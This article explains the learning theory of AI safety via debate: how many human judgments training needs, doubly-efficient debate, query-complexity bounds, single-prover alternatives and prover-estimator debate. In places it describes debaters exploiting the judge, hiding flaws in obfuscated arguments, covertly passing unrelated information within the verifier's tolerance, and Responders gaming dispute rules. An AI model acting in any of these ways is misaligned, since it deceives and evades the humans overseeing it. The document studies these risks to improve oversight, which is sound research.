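# The learning theory of debate training: how many human judgments it takes to train honest debaters

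## Debate training as a learning problem

Debate training is a proposed method for teaching AI systems to answer honestly when people cannot easily check the answers. Two AI systems argue about a question in front of a judge, the judge picks a winner, and a learning algorithm adjusts both systems so that they win more often. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoping that the surest way to win would be to tell the truth and expose the other side's errors.

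In the original proposal the judge is a person, and people's time is expensive. The number of judgments used in training therefore matters, because a learning algorithm may need thousands or millions of games before the debaters play well. Learning theory is the branch of mathematics that puts bounds on such numbers. These bounds hold only under assumptions about the game, the judge and the learner.

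### The game

One complete debate, from question to verdict, is a judged game. In the 2018 version it runs as follows:

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may agree.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and each trains to maximise its own chance of winning.

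The judge also needs an instruction, and Irving and colleagues suggest "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." In their example, the question is where to go on vacation, and one debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali until the first debater points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind. It never covers beaches, prices or the weather in February, because each debater picks the argument most likely to succeed. A short debate can therefore stand in for a very large tree of possible arguments. After training, users need only the answer from step 2.

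Many later models of debate give the two players different jobs. A Proposer gives an answer and defends it, and a Responder attacks it.

### What the central claim covers

The proposal rests on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A liar has to defend a false story against every possible challenge, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw that the judge can recognise. Whether this holds for a given judge and kind of question is an empirical matter, as Irving and colleagues acknowledge. It would fail with a judge who believes whatever is pleasant to hear.

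"AI safety via debate" supports its proposal with a theorem and a small experiment. The theorem concerns an idealised game in which the judge is a fast algorithm that never errs and the debaters have unlimited computing power. Optimal play in this game settles every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but possibly an astronomical amount of time. In the experiment, two debaters saw an image of a handwritten digit, and each committed to an answer about which digit it was. They then took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, a small neural network. The judge named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time when it saw six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won on 88.9 percent of the images.

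The debaters in that experiment were not trained. A search program chose each move by simulating 10,000 continuations and asking the judge to evaluate every one, which took about 60,000 judgments for a single six-pixel game. That is practical when the judge is a small neural network, but not when the judge is a person. So the experiment, like the theorem, is evidence about what happens when both sides play very well, but not about whether training would teach them to play that well.

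The 2018 paper treats convergence to optimal play as a separate, less certain hope. It reports no known theory for why self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself, should converge this way. It describes a cycle that could prevent convergence, in which both debaters learn to be honest and expose lies, lose the skill of exposing lies because there are none left to practise on, and then one starts lying again and wins for a while. Training against a pool of earlier opponents sometimes helps but isn't guaranteed to. The paper also warns that training could be unsafe even if its end point is fine.

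Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, complain that most theory since then has analysed the game for a judge whom the debaters already know, and has largely ignored that debate is a training method. A winning strategy may exist that the debaters never find. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on a debate-trained system. The developer would need separate evidence that training has reached an approximate equilibrium and that a system at such an equilibrium makes few mistakes. Training can also go wrong early. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them.

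### Three numbers

"The cost of debate" can mean three different things, and a bound on one of them may say nothing about the others.

**Judgment queries per game.** A judgment query is one request to the judge, such as asking a person to read a transcript and name a winner. Kenton and colleagues query their model judge eight times per game and average the votes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer unit, the number of bits the judge has to inspect. It proves that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, this number only needs to grow logarithmically with the length of the input. Much of the theory of debate consists of protocols that keep this count low.

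Each debate gives the learner only one verdict, even if the judge can settle it at a glance. The learner may need a great many verdicts to reach a near-honest strategy, meaning one that gives the correct answer on all but a small stated fraction of questions.

**Sampled questions.** Debaters train on a finite set of questions and later face new ones. They could memorise winning arguments for 500 training questions and still argue badly on the 501st. The sampled-question count is how many different training questions it takes for good play to carry over to new questions from the same source.

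The judge's total workload is the product of the first two counts. If each game takes 8 queries and the debaters need 10,000 games, the judge answers 80,000 queries. The number of sampled questions does not enter the product, because training can reuse a question. It does limit how few games are possible, since playing each of 5,000 different questions once takes 5,000 games.

Irving and colleagues suggest reducing the number of human judgments by training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most debates. The total number of judgments stays the same. Humans must still provide enough verdicts to train the predictor, and the debaters can win by exploiting any error it makes.

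### The vocabulary of the bounds

A system that learns alone can aim for the highest reward. When several learners affect one another, the target may instead be an equilibrium, as Ding (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning*. In the definitions below, a strategy is a complete rule for what to say next, given the question and everything said so far.

| Term | Meaning | In a debate |
|---|---|---|
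| Zero-sum game | One player's gain always equals the other's loss | A verdict for the Proposer pays the Proposer +1 and the Responder −1 |
| Nash equilibrium | A pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone | The Proposer answers truthfully, the Responder looks for real flaws, and neither would win more by switching |
| Stackelberg equilibrium | The outcome when one player commits first and the other best-responds to that commitment | The Proposer settles on a way of arguing, knowing that the Responder will train against exactly that |
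| Dominant strategy | A strategy that is best for a player whatever the opponent does | Honesty serves the Proposer at least as well as any alternative, against every possible Responder |
| ε-approximation | An equilibrium condition that holds up to a possible gain of ε | With ε = 0.05, no switch raises a debater's chance of winning by more than five percentage points |
| Regret | How much worse a player has done over many rounds than a comparison strategy would have done | A Responder won 400 of 1,000 games; always asking for a source would have won 550; the regret is 150 |
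| Sample complexity | The number of judged games or labelled examples needed to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability | To know a win rate to within five points, with 95 percent confidence, 738 games are enough |

Some debate games give the Proposer a reward of r and the Responder a reward of 1 − r. The rewards then add up to one instead of zero, which does not change the equilibria.

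Rock-paper-scissors illustrates the difference between the equilibrium concepts. A player who must commit to one shape loses to anyone who sees the commitment, but a player who can commit to choosing each shape with equal probability is at no disadvantage. Von Neumann's minimax theorem extends this result to every zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, provided the players can randomise freely. Elad Hazan's textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) proves the theorem by letting the players learn over repeated rounds, so the proof also gives an algorithm.

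In debate the order can still matter, because the two players may not have the same computing power. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) construct a successful Responder from the Proposer's strategy, which needs somewhat more compute. Their guarantee is of the Stackelberg kind because the Proposer's strategy must be fixed before the construction can start. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) instead obtain dominant strategies, which they say are much more stable and tractable to train for. This is plausible, because a dominant strategy remains the best choice when the opponent changes, while a debater who must best-respond has to adjust again each time.

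An ε-approximate equilibrium limits how much reward a debater gives up, but it does not directly limit how often the debater lies. Suppose the judge is not very good, so an honest answer wins 55 percent of the time and a dishonest one 45 percent. A Proposer who lies on half of all questions wins 50 percent overall and gives up only 0.05. With ε = 0.05, this still counts as equilibrium play for the Proposer, even though half the answers are false. A proof that near-equilibrium play is nearly honest must therefore assume that the judge punishes lies by a definite margin, and a smaller margin requires a smaller ε.

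Regret is the usual way to connect learning to equilibrium. A debater's regret is how much more reward it would have earned by playing the best single strategy in hindsight. If the two debaters' regrets, each divided by the number of games, add up to ε, then their *average* play over those games is an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium. A bound on regret therefore gives a bound on the number of judged games needed to reach a given ε. This guarantee applies only to the average, since the debaters' strategies may still be cycling after the last game.

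### The simplest count

Suppose training has stopped, so neither debater changes. How many judged games does it take just to measure how often the Proposer wins?

Call the true win rate p. Draw N questions independently at random, play one game on each, and let p̂ be the fraction that the Proposer wins. Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, limits the chance that an average of independent outcomes between 0 and 1 strays far from its true mean:

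P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2Nε²)

For the estimate to fail with probability at most δ, it is enough that the right-hand side is no larger than δ. Taking logarithms and solving for N gives

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε = δ = 0.05 this is 3.689/0.005, or 738 games after rounding up. Raising the confidence by cutting δ to 0.001 only about doubles the count, to 1,521, but raising the precision by cutting ε to 0.01, with δ still at 0.05, increases it to 18,445.

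A better statistical method could improve the constants, but the number of games needed would still grow as 1/ε². *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) shows that any decision rule needs more than 1/(4ε²) flips to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads with probability (1 + ε)/2, with 99 percent reliability in both cases. The 738 games measure only how often the Proposer wins. Relating that to how often the Proposer is right requires something like the central claim.

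### Why learning costs more

Training has to compare many strategies to find good ones. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate Proposers and the Responder is fixed. For all 1,000 estimates to be within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence overall, each may fail with probability at most 0.05/1,000. By the formula, each candidate then needs 2,120 games, or 2.12 million in total. The candidates can all play on the same 2,120 questions, so the number of sampled questions roughly triples from 738, while the number of judged games grows almost 2,900-fold. At eight queries a game, the judge would answer about 17 million queries.

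Dropping obviously weak options early would help in easy cases, but not much in the worst case. Slivkins proves that finding the best of K unrelated options then takes a number of trials proportional to K/ε², because a trial of one option reveals nothing about the rest. A thousand is also a very small value for K. A debater with two possible replies in each of just 20 situations already has 2²⁰ strategies, more than a million, and a debater who writes English has far more.

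The Responder also learns, and when it does, those 1,000 win rates go out of date, because they describe play against one particular Responder. Measuring 1,000 Proposers against 1,000 Responders to the same standard would take 3,501 games for each of a million pairs, or about 3.5 billion games. A practical scheme has to get close to equilibrium while playing only a small fraction of those pairs, which is possible only if the game has some structure that makes a verdict on one pair informative about others.

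## Doubly-efficient debate: judgments needed to settle one game

The counts so far assumed that each game's verdict takes eight queries. A verdict on a long piece of work could take far more. Suppose a model drafts a legal contract in which one bad clause can cost millions. An expert who must read every clause before giving a verdict will not give many. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) start from this example in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* and ask how much of the checking the debaters can take over.

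"Doubly efficient" means that both the honest debater and the verifier are efficient. In the 2018 theorem, the honest debater could need unlimited computing power. In doubly-efficient debate, it needs little more computation than the task itself takes, and the verifier needs much less than that. The dishonest debater may still have unlimited computing power.

### One disputed step

The model starts from a procedure that would settle the question if someone carried it out in full. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The procedure is to search the literature, drop studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only certain randomised trials and run a statistical analysis. Most of the steps are mechanical, but deciding whether a study has a clear flaw takes human judgment, and the procedure may require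 that judgment for hundreds of studies.

The mathematical model represents the person as a judgment oracle, which answers yes-or-no questions without revealing how it decides. Both debaters and the verifier can query it. In practice, a real person answers only the verifier's queries, so only those take up human time. The debaters instead predict what a person would say, based on their earlier training or previous games.

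Assume first that people always give the same answer to the same question. A game about a procedure of T steps then goes as follows:

1. The Proposer writes out the whole computation, including the answer it expects from the judge at each human question.
2. The Responder names one step that it considers wrong, and the earlier entries on which that step depends.
3. The verifier reads only those entries and checks the step. This takes one judgment query if the step is a human question, and none if it is mechanical.
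4. The Proposer wins if the step is right and loses if it is wrong.

If its answer is correct, the Proposer can write the true record, in which every step follows from the entries before it. If the answer is incorrect, at least one step must not follow, because a record in which every step follows is the true record and ends in the correct answer. The Responder can find such a step by running the procedure itself.

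The correct side can therefore always win. The completeness level, which is the lowest probability that a correct claim wins when its defender plays honestly, is 1. The soundness level, which is the highest probability that an incorrect claim wins against an honest Responder, is 0. One judgment is enough regardless of how many steps the procedure has.

The verifier must be able to read a few lines of the record without reading all of it. Cross-examination allows this, and also lets each debater question separate copies of the other that cannot communicate. Without cross-examination, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a slower protocol. The Proposer gives the computation's state at its midpoint, the Responder picks the half it disputes, and they repeat this until one step is left. A million-step computation takes 20 halvings, and the verifier has to read a snapshot of the computation's entire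 memory at each one, but the human still answers at most one question.

In another version, the user does not have to supply the procedure. The Proposer first suggests a plan and justifies it, and the debate is about a procedure for checking the plan. The honest debaters' running time is counted only after they have a plan, so the theorem does not cover the effort of finding one.

The harder restriction is that someone has to write out the whole computation. Li and colleagues point out that when an argument splits each claim into q sub-claims, d levels deep, the protocol reduces the judgments to one, but its running time still grows as q^d. With ten sub-claims at each of ten levels, that is on the order of ten billion steps. The recursive protocols in the next section are meant to avoid this growth.

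### When people disagree

Two people shown the same study may disagree about whether it has a clear flaw. The second version of the protocol therefore treats each answer as a random draw, as if the verifier asked a randomly chosen person. This makes the procedure random too, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that it outputs "yes" with probability above 2/3 when the right answer is yes, and below 1/3 when it is no.

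The Proposer can no longer write down *the* answer to a human question, so it states a probability. At each step t:

1. The Proposer announces p̂, its estimate of the probability that the next entry in the record is a yes.
2. Each debater draws a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part to get z.
3. The entry is yes if z is at most p̂, and no otherwise.
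4. The Responder may abort the game and dispute p̂.

If the Responder aborts, the verifier asks r people the disputed question and compares the share who answer yes with p̂. The Responder wins if the two differ by at least 1/(4d), and otherwise the Proposer wins. The protocol fixes r and d in advance. If nobody aborts, the last entry in the record determines the winner.

The joint draw in step 2 stops the Proposer from choosing the entries itself. Otherwise, it could truthfully announce a probability of 3/4 and then write down whichever answer suited it every time. If either debater is honest, the sum makes z uniformly random, whatever the other does.

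The theorem gives this protocol completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5, so the honest side wins at least 60 percent of games against any opponent. The verifier makes on the order of K² judgment queries, where K measures how sensitive the procedure is to small changes in people's answers.

A single verdict is therefore a noisy reward, since the wrong side may win up to two games in five. By Hoeffding's inequality, the majority verdict over 231 repetitions of the game is right with at least 99 percent probability, but this takes up to 231 times as many human judgments.

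### The Lipschitz condition

K has an exact definition. Write O for the judgment oracle, O′ for any other oracle, and M for the procedure. M is K-Lipschitz at O if, for every O′ and every question x,

|P(M says yes to x using O) − P(M says yes to x using O′)| < K · max |P(O says yes to z) − P(O′ says yes to z)|

where the maximum runs over all questions z that one could put to the judge. If every judgment shifts by at most one percentage point, the final answer shifts by less than K points.

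The 2024 conference version of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* illustrates the condition with a poll. The average answer in a population hardly changes when a few people's answers are slightly off, but the XOR of the answers (whether the number of yeses is odd or even) flips when one person changes their mind. The paper argues that a procedure this sensitive is hardly worth running, because nobody knows the judges' probabilities exactly.

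That is persuasive for XOR and less so for some ordinary tasks. Some examples show how K behaves:

- **One opinion.** The procedure picks a person at random and reports the answer. K is about 1.
- **A clear majority.** The procedure takes the majority of a large panel, and 90 percent of people would say yes. The probability has to fall by 40 points before the result changes, so K is about 1/0.4, or 2.5. If opinion is almost evenly split, K grows with the square root of the panel's size.
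- **Every clause must pass.** A contract is valid only if raters approve all of its 1,000 clauses. Lowering each approval probability from 1 to 0.999 lowers the chance that the whole contract passes from 1 to 0.37. For smaller changes the ratio approaches 1,000, so K is 1,000.

The last example resembles the contract that motivated the work. One query settles a dispute about the contract if the judge's answers are fixed, but if they are even slightly noisy, K is as large as the number of clauses, and a bound that grows as K² is worse than reading the whole contract. The theorem always applies, because any procedure of T steps satisfies the condition with K proportional to T, but it saves work only when K is much smaller than √T.

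### Why the length drops out

If the Responder lets every step pass, the debaters have simulated a run of the procedure with the Proposer's announced estimates in place of the oracle's true yes-probabilities. If every estimate is within 1/d of the truth, the Lipschitz condition limits the total effect on the answer to K/d, regardless of the number of steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues set d = ⌈150K⌉, which keeps the effect to at most 1/150.

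The required precision therefore depends only on K. Checking a probability to a precision of about 1/d takes a number of samples proportional to d², for the same reason that the simple count in the previous section grew as 1/ε². A game ends at the first dispute, so the verifier needs to check only one probability.

The debaters' workload does depend on the length of the computation. They have to get all T estimates right, so in the proof they draw 192d² ln(100T) samples at every step. For K = 1 and a million steps, that is about 80 million simulated judgments per step, which take computing time but no human time.

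The proof of completeness starts from the procedure's 2/3 probability of accepting a correct claim, subtracts 1/150 for imprecise estimates, and multiplies twice by 49/50 for the chance of unlucky samples. The result is about 0.634, which the theorem rounds down to 3/5. For an incorrect claim, the corresponding bound is 1/3 + 1/150 + 1/25 + 1/50, which is exactly 2/5.

### Twenty million judgments

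At a disputed human question the verifier draws r = 192d² log 100 samples. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, restate the protocol with the same d and r, and both values match the 2023 original. (They also credit it with a completeness level of 2/3, which is more than the original proof gives.) The logarithm is the natural one, as the proof's use of it shows. For K = 1,

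d = 150, d² = 22,500, r = 192 × 22,500 × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million.

So one dispute takes about 20 million human judgments. It takes about 80 million for K = 2 and about 20 trillion for the contract with K = 1,000.

Part of this comes from a loose proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a version of the Chernoff bound under which the verifier's estimate misses by 1/(8d) or more with probability below 1/50. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same guarantee with 32d² ln 100 samples, or 3.3 million for K = 1. Their computer-checked version in the proof language Lean has different constants, and they advise readers to trust those if in doubt. Improving the constants doesn't remove the d² factor, though. A hundred raters can estimate a probability only to within about 15 percentage points at the same confidence, so the Proposer could misstate every step by roughly that much.

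"Constant" therefore means only that r does not grow with T, and r can still be large. Running the procedure once in full, with people answering every question, takes at most T judgments and gives the right answer with probability above 2/3. With the original constants and K = 1, a disputed debate needs fewer judgments than that only if the procedure asks people more than 20 million questions. r also varies across tasks, because it depends on K. The conference slides by Brown-Cohen and colleagues omit the Lipschitz condition and state the result as O(1) judgments for any problem that a probabilistic algorithm can solve.

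The constants also require debaters to predict their judges very accurately. In the proof for K = 1, an honest Proposer estimates each probability to within 1/1,200. Suppose it announces that 75 percent of raters would see a flaw in a certain study, and the Responder disputes this. The Proposer loses if the measured share differs from 75 percent by more than about 0.17 percentage points. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that their model may assume AI systems are more powerful here than they are, and leave open whether roughly correct predictions would be enough.

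The theorem's guarantee covers only the verdict, not the rest of the transcript. Holland and colleagues show that a Proposer can adjust its estimates slightly, within this tolerance, to pass the verifier information about an unrelated matter with little effect on its chance of winning. The amount of information it can pass grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

It also takes the judge's answers as the standard of truth. Irving writes in a later post on systematic human error that theoretical models of debate assume the full procedure, with all its human answers, would give a safe result. If most people misjudge a certain kind of flaw, the protocol reproduces their mistake.

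### What a training run would pay

The 20 million judgments are a cost per dispute. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, gives the core of the protocol as Lean code, and it calls the verifier only when the Responder rejects a step. A game without a dispute uses no judgments at all. If a training run has N games and the Responder disputes a human question in a fraction f of them, the total is

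N × f × r

With r at 19.9 million, 10,000 games require 199 billion judgments if every game ends in such a dispute and about 2 billion if one in a hundred does. The version with fixed answers requires at most 10,000 judgments for the same number of games.

The rules don't guarantee that f will fall as the Proposer becomes honest, even though there is less to dispute, because the Responder faces no penalty for a failed challenge beyond losing the game. A Responder that is almost certain to lose, with one human question still to come, will lose if it stays silent. If it disputes that question, it has a chance of up to 2 percent of winning, because the verifier may draw an unlucky sample. A Responder trained only to win would therefore learn to dispute hopeless games, and each such dispute would use the full r judgments. A penalty for failed challenges might prevent this, but the theorem does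 not cover a game with that change.

The theorem does not cover how the debaters learn, so N remains unknown. Later sections discuss how large N has to be.

### Counting the bits a judge reads

A judgment query can require anything from glancing at a sentence to spending an afternoon reading a scientific paper. In their 2026 paper on query complexity, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a smaller unit and count the bits a verifier reads. The debate query complexity of a yes-or-no function f is the fewest bits that a verifier has to read, from the input and the transcript together, to decide f correctly whenever the honest side plays optimally. The debaters have unlimited computing power, and the transcript can be any length.

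The main tool is again a written-out computation with one disputed step. Suppose a circuit of s logic gates computes f. The first debater writes down the output of every gate, and the second writes down the index of a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The verifier reads the index, which takes log s bits (logarithms in this part are to base 2), and then the gate's claimed output and two inputs, which take one bit each. The total is log(s) + 3 bits. For a billion gates that is 33 bits, 30 of which only identify the gate to check.

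By the 2018 theorem, a debate with a fast verifier can decide any problem in PSPACE. The verifier's own computation has polynomial size, so one debater can write it out too, and the other can point to a mistake in it. The verifier then needs to read only O(log n) bits for an input of n bits.

The converse also holds. A verifier that reads only a·log n bits can reach at most n^a different positions, even if it chooses each position based on what it has already read. The debaters can leave out the rounds it never reads, and a polynomial-size table can describe everything it does. The functions that a debate can decide with O(log n) bits are therefore exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a polynomially long advice string that depends only on the length of the input.

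The count cannot go much lower. If the answer depends on all n input bits, the verifier must be able to read any of them, and a verifier that reads ℓ bits can choose from at most 2^ℓ positions. So ℓ must be at least log n. A verifier that chooses positions at random and may err a third of the time still needs to read at least log(n) − 3 bits.

For an input of a million bits, the lower bound is about 20. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that around 20 queries are enough for such an input no matter how complex the problem is, but their proofs don't support this in general because the upper bound depends on circuit size. For a circuit of n² gates, the upper bound would be 43 bits.

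The gap between the two bounds is tied to an old problem in complexity theory, proving lower bounds on circuit size. For a function computed by a circuit with s gates, log(s) + 3 bits are always enough. If someone proved that an explicit function in NP needs log(n) + 6 bits, it would follow that every circuit for that function needs at least 8n gates. The best lower bound that the paper cites for such functions is about 5n, so proving that debate needs even slightly more bits than the minimum would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

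These numbers are much smaller than 20 million, but they measure something else. A verifier that reads 33 bits looks up a gate in a circuit that everyone knows and applies its truth table. A machine could do this, since it never involves deciding whether a study is flawed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list questions about human values as an open problem for their measure. They also leave open whether the logarithmic count still holds when the debaters' computing power is limited. An honest debater can evaluate a circuit of moderate size, but for a general problem in PSPACE it may have to do an enormous amount of computation before the verifier reads its few bits.

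### One prover and random checks

Complexity theorists can verify long computations with a single untrusted prover. Their methods rewrite the computation as algebra, which requires access to its inner workings, and we have no access to a human judge's inner workings. The central theorems about single provers are false when the computation includes a black-box oracle. Competition between two debaters avoids this problem.

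Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, look for conditions under which one prover is enough. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method works for every computation with an oracle. If the result depends on all of the judge's answers, the verifier has to check each one, because there is no opponent to point out a false one.

Their main condition is robustness. A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. The cheapest protocol for this case has four stages:

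1. The prover runs the computation and records every question to the judge with its answer.
2. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, after which it cannot change any entry without detection.
3. It proves, with a standard cryptographic protocol, that the computation says yes if the answers in the record are right.
4. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, has the prover reveal them and puts those questions to the real judge.

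If more than a fraction ε of the answers are false, the random checks miss all of them with probability at most 1/e², or about 14 percent. If fewer are false, the output is still right because of robustness. Chen and colleagues prove an overall error of at most 1/2 per run, and repeating the run reduces it. For ε = 0.01, one run takes 200 judgments, so ten runs take 2,000 and bring the error below one in a thousand.

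The fair comparison is with the first debate protocol above, since Chen and colleagues also assume that the judge always gives the same answer to the same question. In that protocol, the Responder leads the verifier straight to the error, so the verifier needs only one judgment. Without a Responder, the verifier has to find an error by chance, which takes on the order of 1/ε judgments. In the contract example, one bad clause among 1,000 changes the verdict, so ε must be below 1/1,000 and the verifier would need more than 2,000 random checks. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust through redundancy, such as rephrasing a question or taking a majority among several people, but each answer then requires more judgments.

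The four-stage protocol is also secure only against provers that cannot break its cryptography. Chen and colleagues have a version without that assumption, but it needs more queries, roughly in proportion to the number of layers in which questions depend on earlier answers.

Their other condition applies to the oracle instead of the computation. If a low-degree polynomial describes all of the oracle's answers, one query is enough. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes its questions and another that encodes the answers, and the verifier compares the second with the oracle at a single random point. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so a false record of the answers will almost certainly fail this check. A database can be extended to a polynomial of this kind, but a person's judgments cannot, because the random point will usually not correspond to any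 question a person could be asked.

Chen and colleagues motivate their work by objecting that debate requires two equally able models, one of them truthful. This objection is only partly fair to doubly-efficient debate. The honest debater can beat a far stronger opponent if it can run the procedure and predict the judge. Neither debater has to be truthful from the start, because the theorem shows that the game rewards truthful play. But the theorem guarantees nothing when neither side plays honestly, and using a single prover removes the need for a competent opponent.

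Neither approach helps with a task that nobody can write a procedure for. Chen and colleagues name this as an open problem, because in their setting the computation is exactly specified and the verifier only lacks the resources to run it.

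## Prover-estimator debate and its 2026 successor: arguments built from uncertain claims

Unlike doubly-efficient debate, recursive debate does not require the debaters to write out the whole argument. The Proposer splits its claim into q sub-claims, the debate moves to one of them, and the Proposer splits that one in turn. After d rounds, a person judges a single small claim. The debate follows only one of the q^d paths through the tree of sub-claims, so somebody has to know which path leads to a lie in order to expose it.

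### Flaws that neither debater can find

Suppose two debaters are asked whether a 600-digit number is prime, and the number is the product of two large primes. Both debaters learn from a fast test (Miller-Rabin) that it is not prime. The test does not reveal the factors, and no known method finds them quickly.

A dishonest Proposer answers that the number is prime. It divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but they would have to factor the number to say which one. If the Responder guesses a range, the Proposer divides it into ten smaller ranges. At the end, a person checks one candidate factor and almost certainly finds that it does not divide the number, so the Proposer wins.

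This is the obfuscated arguments problem. In their paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that it also emerged naturally in earlier debate experiments. The judge can't simply side with a Responder who says there must be a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest Responder can say the same about an honest argument.

Guessing also slows training. If one sub-claim in each round is false, a random path ends at a false claim with probability 1/q^d, so it would take about q^d games for the Responder to catch the lie once.

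### Probabilities instead of objections

Prover-estimator debate no longer asks the Responder to find the flaw. The Responder (the "estimator") states how likely each sub-claim is to be true, and the Proposer (the "prover") earns rewards by showing that these probabilities are wrong. A game runs as follows:

1. The Proposer answers the question yes or no, and the Responder states the probability that the right answer is yes.
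2. The protocol draws a yes or no with that probability. If the draw matches the Proposer's answer, the Proposer earns a small initial reward.
3. The Proposer says whether the Responder's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. It then splits the claim into q sub-claims.
4. The Responder gives a probability for each sub-claim in turn. After each one, the protocol draws true or false with that probability, and the Responder may take the draws so far into account.
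5. A fixed rule, such as "all must be true", turns the draws into a truth value for the current claim. The Proposer gains if this differs from the Responder's earlier probability in the direction it named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
6. The Proposer picks one sub-claim, and steps 3 to 5 repeat for it.
7. In the last round, a person judges one basic claim, and the Proposer gains or loses according to how far the Responder's probability was from that judgment.

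The game is zero-sum, and the stakes grow by a constant factor each round, so the final human check counts most. The evidence for the claim the human checks comes from a copy of the Proposer that has not seen the debate, so the Proposer can't adapt the evidence to the path the debate took. Each game uses one judgment query.

In the factoring example, the Responder is sure that the number is not prime but has no idea where the factor lies. Suppose for simplicity that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor. The Responder gives the first range a 9/10 chance of containing none. As long as every draw comes out "no factor", it gives the second range 8/9, the third 7/8 and so on, down to 0 for the last. Once a draw puts the factor in one range, the Responder gives the remaining ranges 1. The draws then always produce exactly one false sub-claim, which agrees with the Responder's certainty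 that the main claim is false, so the Proposer has no inconsistency to exploit.

Each range has an overall probability of 9/10. The Responder is off by only 0.1 if the Proposer moves to a range without a factor, and by about 0.01 if the Proposer hides a flaw in the same way again. The Proposer can gain very little because it doesn't know where the Responder is wrong either.

### Stability, and what the correction changed

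The same freedom lets a dishonest Responder attack a true claim by casting slight doubt on many sub-claims at once. The protocol can therefore guarantee honest Proposers a reward only if their arguments are not too sensitive to small changes in the sub-claims' probabilities. In the corrected paper, a split is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the main claim comes out wrong with probability at most ρε whenever the overall probability of each sub-claim is within ε of the truth.

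The 2025 version had an error here, which a July 2026 revision corrected. The earlier definition required the probability of each sub-claim, conditional on the draws before it, to be within ε of the truth. The new definition uses only overall probabilities and lets the Responder correlate its errors in any way. The earlier ρ was below 1, so errors had to shrink on their way up the tree. The new ρ is at least 1, and errors may grow by that factor.

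The change matters even for a simple majority vote. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 papers support it, all 99 do, and ε is 0.1. If the Responder gives every paper a probability of at least 90 percent whatever the earlier draws were, the chance that 50 or more come out false is practically zero. But the Responder can also assign a 19.8 percent probability to 50 randomly chosen papers all coming out false together. Each paper still has an overall probability of 90 percent, yet the main claim is now false with probability 19.8 percent, so ρ is 1.98 under the new definition. If all q sub-claims must be true, ρ equals q, so a long chain of necessary steps is as unstable as an argument can be.

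### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 6.1 has one part for honest Proposers and one for dishonest ones. With the corrected definition, the stakes' growth factor is ρ, and the initial reward is 1/ρ^(d+1).

The **completeness** result assumes that the Proposer can correctly answer the question and every sub-claim in its argument (the paper calls this provability), and that every split is ρ-stable. Under these assumptions, an honest Proposer earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, however powerful the Responder is.

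**Soundness** means that for every Proposer that is right on a fraction c of questions, some Responder holds the Proposer's average payoff to at most c/ρ^(d+1) + η. The tolerance η can be arbitrarily small, but a smaller η requires a larger Responder.

The completeness proof relies on the rising stakes. Suppose ρ = 4 and the Responder gives a true main claim a probability of only 36 percent, an error of 64 points. To stay consistent, it has to be wrong by at least 16 points on some sub-claim in the next round, then by 4 points, then by 1. The honest Proposer always follows the largest error. The error can shrink by a factor of four per round, but the stakes rise by the same factor, so the Responder cannot reduce what it will lose. When the human check exposes the error, the Responder loses four times what it gained by lying at the start.

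The soundness proof constructs a Responder whose probabilities the Proposer cannot distinguish, on average, from the true answers. The construction starts with equal probabilities and searches for a test, built from a few calls to the Proposer, that distinguishes them from the true answers. If such a test exists, the construction adjusts the probabilities to counter it and searches again. Regret bounds for online gradient descent show that this process stops after a limited number of adjustments.

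Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody can run this procedure, because each adjustment requires the true answers. The proof shows that a suitable Responder exists, but training still has to find it. The Responder's size also grows in proportion to 2^(3q)/η². For ten sub-claims, 2^(3q) is about a billion, and for 99 it has 90 digits, so the guarantee is meaningful only when q is small.

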